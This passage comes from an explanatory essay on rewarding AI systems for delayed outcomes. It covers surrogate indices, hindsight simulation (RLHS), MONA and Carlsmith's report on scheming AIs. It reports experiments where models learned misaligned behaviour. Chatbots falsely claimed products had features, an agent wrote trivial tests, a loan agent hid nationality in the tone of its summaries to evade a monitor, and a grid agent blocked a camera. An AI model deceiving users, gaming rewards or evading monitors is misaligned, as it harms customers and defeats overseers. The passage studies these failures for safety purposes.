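This is strong evidence for using partial outcomes, because the test measured the real 60-day result. It does not test the full algorithm, since neither system explored deliberately. The method also needs outcomes that emerge gradually, as listening does. A flaw that stays hidden until a database reaches ten million records may give no early sign.

### A surrogate index as a value function

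A surrogate index is much like a learned value function, since both replace a late outcome with an early prediction. The early measurements S and the background information X correspond to the state. Using the index requires assuming that S and X carry the whole effect, and bootstrapping requires the same assumption about the state. In the key-and-door world, holding the key has a value of 8. If the agent could pick up a fake key that looked the same, a value function would still predict 8, much as the index predicts high retention after clickbait.

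Spotify's system grew out of this idea. Earlier researchers at the company started from a Q-function and simplified it by assuming that a recommendation matters mainly because it can start a listening habit. A podcast's score is the probability that the user will try it, multiplied by the number of days they are expected to listen if they do.

A value function belongs to a particular policy, whereas an index comes from records of people using the old product. If a site adopts clickbait permanently, users will see it every week, but the index predicts what would happen if they saw it for one week and the old headlines for the rest of the year. Sigerson and colleagues list such permanent changes as an open problem.

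An agent that plays a short game sees the real reward at the end of every episode and uses it to correct its value function. A surrogate index can be corrected this way only if someone keeps measuring the long-term outcome.

### How optimization breaks the link

A surrogate can predict well until people start trying to raise it. One participant in the workshop described a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. That activity would then reflect the notification instead of a habit, and would no longer predict day-60 activity well.

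The danger grows with the number of options the developer considers. Suppose one in 1,000 possible changes exploits a flaw in the index, so that its predicted gain is 10 points but its real effect is a loss of 3. If every other change has a smaller predicted gain, a team will choose the bad one whenever it is among the options. The chance that it is among them is 1% if the team compares 10 random changes and 63% if it compares 1,000. Reinforcement learning can try far more behaviours than any product team, and it moves the policy toward whatever scores highest.

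Good results from past experiments are therefore limited evidence that a surrogate would work as a training reward. Zhang and colleagues at Netflix applied their index to tests that had already run. Yang and colleagues did optimize a policy against theirs, but in their first experiment the policy could only choose who got one particular discount.

A *holdout* can reveal when the link between early measurements and late outcomes has broken. The company keeps a random group of users on the old version and compares their late outcomes with everyone else's. In the clickbait example, about 2,100 users in each group would be enough to detect the fall from 65% to 62% at two standard errors, but the company would have to wait a year for the result. Holdouts also deprive some users of real improvements and take work to maintain. If the company keeps changing the main version, the holdout measures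 the combined effect of all the changes and cannot show which one caused the harm.

Developers can also re-estimate the link as new outcomes arrive. In July 2019, Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers and six different offers, including a thank-you email. They kept some randomness in who got an offer so they could learn from the results and update the policy. They found some evidence that subscribers' responses had changed since the first experiment, and based the new policy only on the newer data. The new policy gave a quarter of subscribers only the thank-you email and about half one of the two smallest discounts. They estimated it would raise three-year revenue by $30 per subscriber, but this figure also came from a surrogate index, because three years had not passed.

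An index for one-year outcomes can only be re-estimated once those outcomes are known, so it always reflects treatments from at least a year ago. OpenAI has often removed recent models from ChatGPT sooner than that. Sigerson and colleagues also found broad agreement that an index works well only for changes similar to those it was built on. For example, an index based on notification experiments may mislead a team that is changing the ranking.

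They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, though even a few such experiments can help check a surrogate. They add that chatbot developers may face the same problem when they change a model or its instructions. For example, a developer could reward career advice according to whether students enrol in the course the model suggested. To find out whether enrolment is a good surrogate, the developer would have to follow some of those students until they qualified or dropped out.

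## Can simulated outcomes or a judge's foresight replace the wait?

A developer who cannot wait for students to qualify could have a second model simulate what happens to them and reward the advice according to the simulated result. The developer could instead ask a knowledgeable judge, on the day of the advice, how well it is likely to turn out. Both methods provide a reward quickly, but the reward depends on a prediction, so the developer has to know whether the prediction is accurate and whether the model in training can influence it.

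### Foresight and hindsight

Ordinary feedback on a chatbot often contains a prediction too. A customer who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two values that a rating can reflect:

foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

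hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a simulator's beliefs

Here, s is the true state of the world, such as the features of a television, and U(s) is the total reward the user can expect from that state onward. The chatbot can change the user's beliefs by what it tells them, but it can't change the simulator's beliefs if the simulator never sees the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A cheap television's listing doesn't give its resolution, and there is a 10% chance that it has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, so the purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer is 95% sure of it, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Training on the customer's immediate rating therefore rewards the false claim, while training on ratings that customers give after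 unpacking the television would penalize it.

Developers train on immediate reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) rewards a model for replies that are likely to get a "love" reaction, partly because such reactions correlate with long-term retention. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. This shows the reward model can predict reactions, but not that the reactions reflect a benefit to users. The paper recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the reward alone would put too much weight on a positive tone.

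### Training on simulated purchases

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a simulator then reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs. The judge compares two such encounters and picks the one with better service. Developers train the chatbot on the judge's choices in the usual way.

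Liang and colleagues tested this in three settings: an online store, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each scenario, the customer had one essential requirement and chose among three options with eight features each. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as customer, simulator and judge. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test scenarios.

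The researchers measured the customer's true utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that does not meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

For example, if two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the online store, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains on scores from a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons.

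| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost completely satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it generates new replies during training and so finds more that the judge rates highly. With simulated hindsight, the average purchase was worthwhile, but its true utility of 0.18 was far below the 1 that a customer gets from the cheapest suitable product. With Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight raised true utility.

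Hindsight helps only with the facts it reveals. In the main version, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, the judge learns about the chosen product but not about the others. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the judge learned that it met the requirement. The purchase scores only 770/950 = 0.81 because the cheaper model also met the requirement, but the judge could not see that. A fuller version reveals the facts about every option, but in real life people seldom find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

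### Tests with people and other tasks

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate is the share who returned it.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
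|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. First ratings also correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other one.

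The difference in utility is more than five standard errors if participants count as independent. But they saw only ten scenarios, with replies written in advance, so the result depends more on the choice of scenarios than the standard error reflects. The session took about five minutes, and nobody bought a real product. The study shows that training on simulated outcomes can help real people judge advice correctly when the outcome follows within minutes, but it does not test predictions about the following year.

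In a separate check, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same store as the majority of participants in all ten scenarios. Ten matches out of ten would occur more than 5% of the time even if the true agreement rate were only 75%. The participants in this check also chose a store after the conversation, so it tests whether the model imitates customers and doesn't show whether it can predict what happens to them later.

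The researchers then gave the Llama-3-8B models tests unrelated to shopping. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing would score about 0.50. TrustLLM measures several kinds of trustworthiness.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
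| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average on made-up information | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM, shift toward the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

Training on simulated purchases improved all six scores, and training on immediate feedback made all six worse. Several of the changes are small and the scores are given without margins of error, but the consistent direction suggests that what the chatbots learned about honesty also applies outside the store.

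### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even with an inaccurate simulator. If the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, while immediate feedback produced a true utility of −0.71.

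In that test, though, the outcome was already in the list of features, so the simulator did not have to forecast anything. A simulator of career advice would have to predict how a person will cope with a three-year course, and its errors could favour one kind of advice.

Suppose 70% of students complete a nursing course and 50% complete an accounting course, but the simulator predicts 50% for nursing and 80% for accounting. Suppose also that 30% of students choose accounting when a chatbot compares the courses honestly, and 90% do when it exaggerates accounting's appeal.

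| | Honest comparison | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Students who choose accounting | 30% | 90% |
| Simulated completion rate | 59% | 77% |
| Real completion rate | 64% | 52% |

As the argument requires, the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the student. Training still rewards the exaggeration because exaggerating changes what the student does. Simulated hindsight removes the reward for making a bad choice look good, but not the reward for steering people toward whatever the simulator rates highly. Even training with a perfect simulator would reward exaggerating the appeal of nursing, unless the judge also penalized dishonesty. Errors that vary at random from case to case do less harm because they average out over more comparisons.

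Liang and colleagues also prove a bound, but it concerns how far into the future the judge can see. If the judge sees N steps of the real outcome, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at a step. With daily steps, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 73 after 30 days, out of a possible 100, but no more than 2.5 after a year. A simulator can generate a year as easily as a month, so this kind of error is cheap to reduce. The bound gives no protection against a simulated year that differs from the real one.

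A simulator of advice has to predict the user's behaviour as well as the world's. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) notes that a description of a user may look reasonable and still fail to reproduce what the user does. Its method simulates a conversation from the description, has a judge compare the simulated user with the real one, and rewrites the description to correct the differences. This works for conversations because the real one is already on record. A developer who wanted to correct predictions about whether a student will qualify as a nurse in the same way would need records of students who had already qualified or dropped out. Old records can supply these, but as with a surrogate index, the link between early signs and the final outcome may have changed since.

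Some developers use simulated users to increase engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tested its simulator by changing five-star ratings in a user's history to one star. The user's predicted interest in related items fell sharply, which is the right direction, but the test does not show that the size of the drop is right. The paper also compared recommendation policies over ten simulated rounds. The simulated user supplied the rewards, so a policy that exploited an error in the simulator would also have scored well.

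### Rewarding each step in advance

A rating for a single reply already rewards the model without waiting for later results. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) extended this approach to tasks with many steps. An overseer judges each action when the agent takes it, and later rewards cannot change that action's credit.

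Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest action value, r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], which includes the rewards at later steps. MONA instead maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and having the overseer supply the missing future. In effect, the overseer is a critic, as in one-step temporal-difference learning, but nobody trains this critic on the rewards that follow.

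MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward for a bad result through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns one reward for writing correct tests and another for the share of them the program passes. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9, but the program passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses only the 0.9 for the tests themselves, so the agent has no reason to make them easier.

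Farquhar and colleagues formalize this with a diagram of which variables influence which rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action, for example through flattery. MONA does not prevent this.

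### What happened in the tests

The first experiment used the programming task, with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. In all ten runs of each method, the two agents got the same kinds of reward for each step. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and scored higher on them, but its programs did worse than the MONA agent's on thorough tests it had not seen.

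In the second test, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never found any. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as the permitted information allowed.

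The third was a small grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so it could collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks so that multi-step hacking would raise the reward and be easy to recognize. The tests show that MONA removes the incentive for such hacking, but they don't measure how common that incentive is in ordinary work. Two of the tasks had only two steps. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, the expected hack never became stable under ordinary training, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

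Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the grid task. He used the original researchers' released data, without repeating the full training, to confirm that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. He then replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best agent under the learned overseer never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

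An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. He also trained his learned overseer to recognize cheating, while MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognize it.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

In the key-and-door world, an overseer who knows that the key works 80% of the time gives taking it an approval of 8, for a total of 7 after the immediate reward of −1, and gives walking past an approval of 1. If the overseer instead believes that the key works 15% of the time, taking it scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the agent learns to walk past. The agent may still try the key now and then and open the door, but it never credits those rewards to the earlier choice to take the key. Ordinary reinforcement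 learning would correct the mistake after enough episodes.

The overseer's estimate does not have to be exact, because taking the key is the better choice as long as the overseer puts its success rate above 20%. Even an estimate of 25% leads to the right behaviour. Similarly, in the grid task, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and let the agent plan a few steps ahead on its own. For each level of error, they could find a planning distance at which the agent did well without cheating. A longer distance made up for poorer approval, but beyond some point the agent began to block the camera.

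They also prove that if the approval equals the true value of each state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the expert's policy is optimal, the agent finds an optimal policy too. A MONA agent can therefore outperform its overseer, since recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of it. But it will not learn a step whose value nobody can see in advance. The researchers' example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake and realized only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer would have rated it poorly.

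A simulator can supply better predictions, but rewarding an agent for simulated outcomes can restore the incentive that MONA is supposed to remove. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulated result. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the summary according to the copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the simulation accurately reproduced the decision-maker's response to tone.

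They describe a range of ways to set the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines completing the task personally | Rules out plans that only the agent could carry out |
| The overseer estimates the action's value if the agent continues | Misses whatever the overseer cannot foresee |
| A prediction market or research team makes the estimate | May notice a hack and predict a high reward without mentioning it |
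| The overseer completes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent completes the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning if the simulation is accurate |
| The real outcome | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS belongs in the lower half of this table. Liang and colleagues expect it to improve as simulators become more accurate, whereas Farquhar and colleagues expect accurate simulation to bring multi-step hacking back. These predictions are compatible, because a more accurate simulator more reliably exposes a false claim about a television and also more reliably rewards a plan that produces good-looking results by bad means.

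Farquhar and colleagues reply directly to RLHS, which they regard as a remedy for flattery, a single-step behavior. They would rather combine foresight with other ways of helping overseers judge single steps. The shopping experiments do not rule out this approach. The judge gave poor immediate feedback because it knew only what the chatbot had told the customer. A judge with the list of features could have spotted the false claim about 8K without simulating a purchase. No such list exists for a choice between nursing and accounting, and a judge's foresight about such a choice might be no better than a simulator's.

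### Is it safe to reward distant results?

Most methods in the earlier sections try to carry credit further back from a late result. If an agent can game that result, they also carry credit back to the first steps of its plan to do so. An agent rewarded for a company's profit after a year could learn to hide losses until the year is over, and a better method would credit the accounting change in January that made this possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

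Monitoring does not necessarily solve the problem if the monitor is part of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software, and a scanner that detects the software. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing the software unless the overseer saw some use for the compression.

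The philosopher Carlsmith raises a different concern in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. Such a system would need a goal that extends beyond the episode, which he defines as the period whose consequences can affect training. If a developer rewards a model for results a month later, training directly punishes it for ignoring that month. But as with a five-minute episode, training doesn't directly push the model to care about anything after the episode ends, and it punishes the model for sacrificing reward within the episode for some later benefit.

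Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. A model trained on longer episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and gets better at predicting them, and both could help it pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He calls this intuition hazy and says he cannot justify it. The experiments in the two methods' papers don't test it.

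Relying on a judge's foresight does not avoid this concern. Carlsmith considers a developer who wants a model to maximize profit over a year but has no time to train it on many episodes that long. The developer could instead reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to long-term profit. If that works, the model has acquired a goal that reaches beyond the episode, and the episode's length does not limit how far. If it fails, the model may have learned to please the judge instead. MONA shortens the period over which training rewards a plan, but the judge's approval can still be based on effects expected many years later.

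Carlsmith also gives a reason to prefer observed results. A judge might correctly foresee that a model's plan will make a company successful in three years but miss the harm the plan will do to other people. A reward based on what happened could count that harm. The judge's assessment is noisier, so it is less able to distinguish a model pursuing the intended result from one pursuing something similar but harmful.

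The same applies to the software that corrupts a customer's records after six months. A reviewer who overlooks the faulty line approves it, and under MONA the corrupted records never lower that line's credit. A simulator that doesn't model the fault will also miss it. The next model then learns to write the same line.

How much this matters depends on which mistakes are more common and which do more damage. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They want it ready for systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, and for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. Some other safety researchers doubt that developers would accept MONA's lower performance while they can fix each failure as it appears. But a developer who waits for visible failures will miss a hack that looks like success.

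Late results could also reach the model through the judge. Once reviewers learn why the records became corrupted, they can mark down similar code from the next model. Their approval then depends partly on outcomes, so an agent could exploit whatever they misunderstood about those outcomes. But a plan that games the result would earn credit only if it also convinced a reviewer who had studied how earlier plans turned out.
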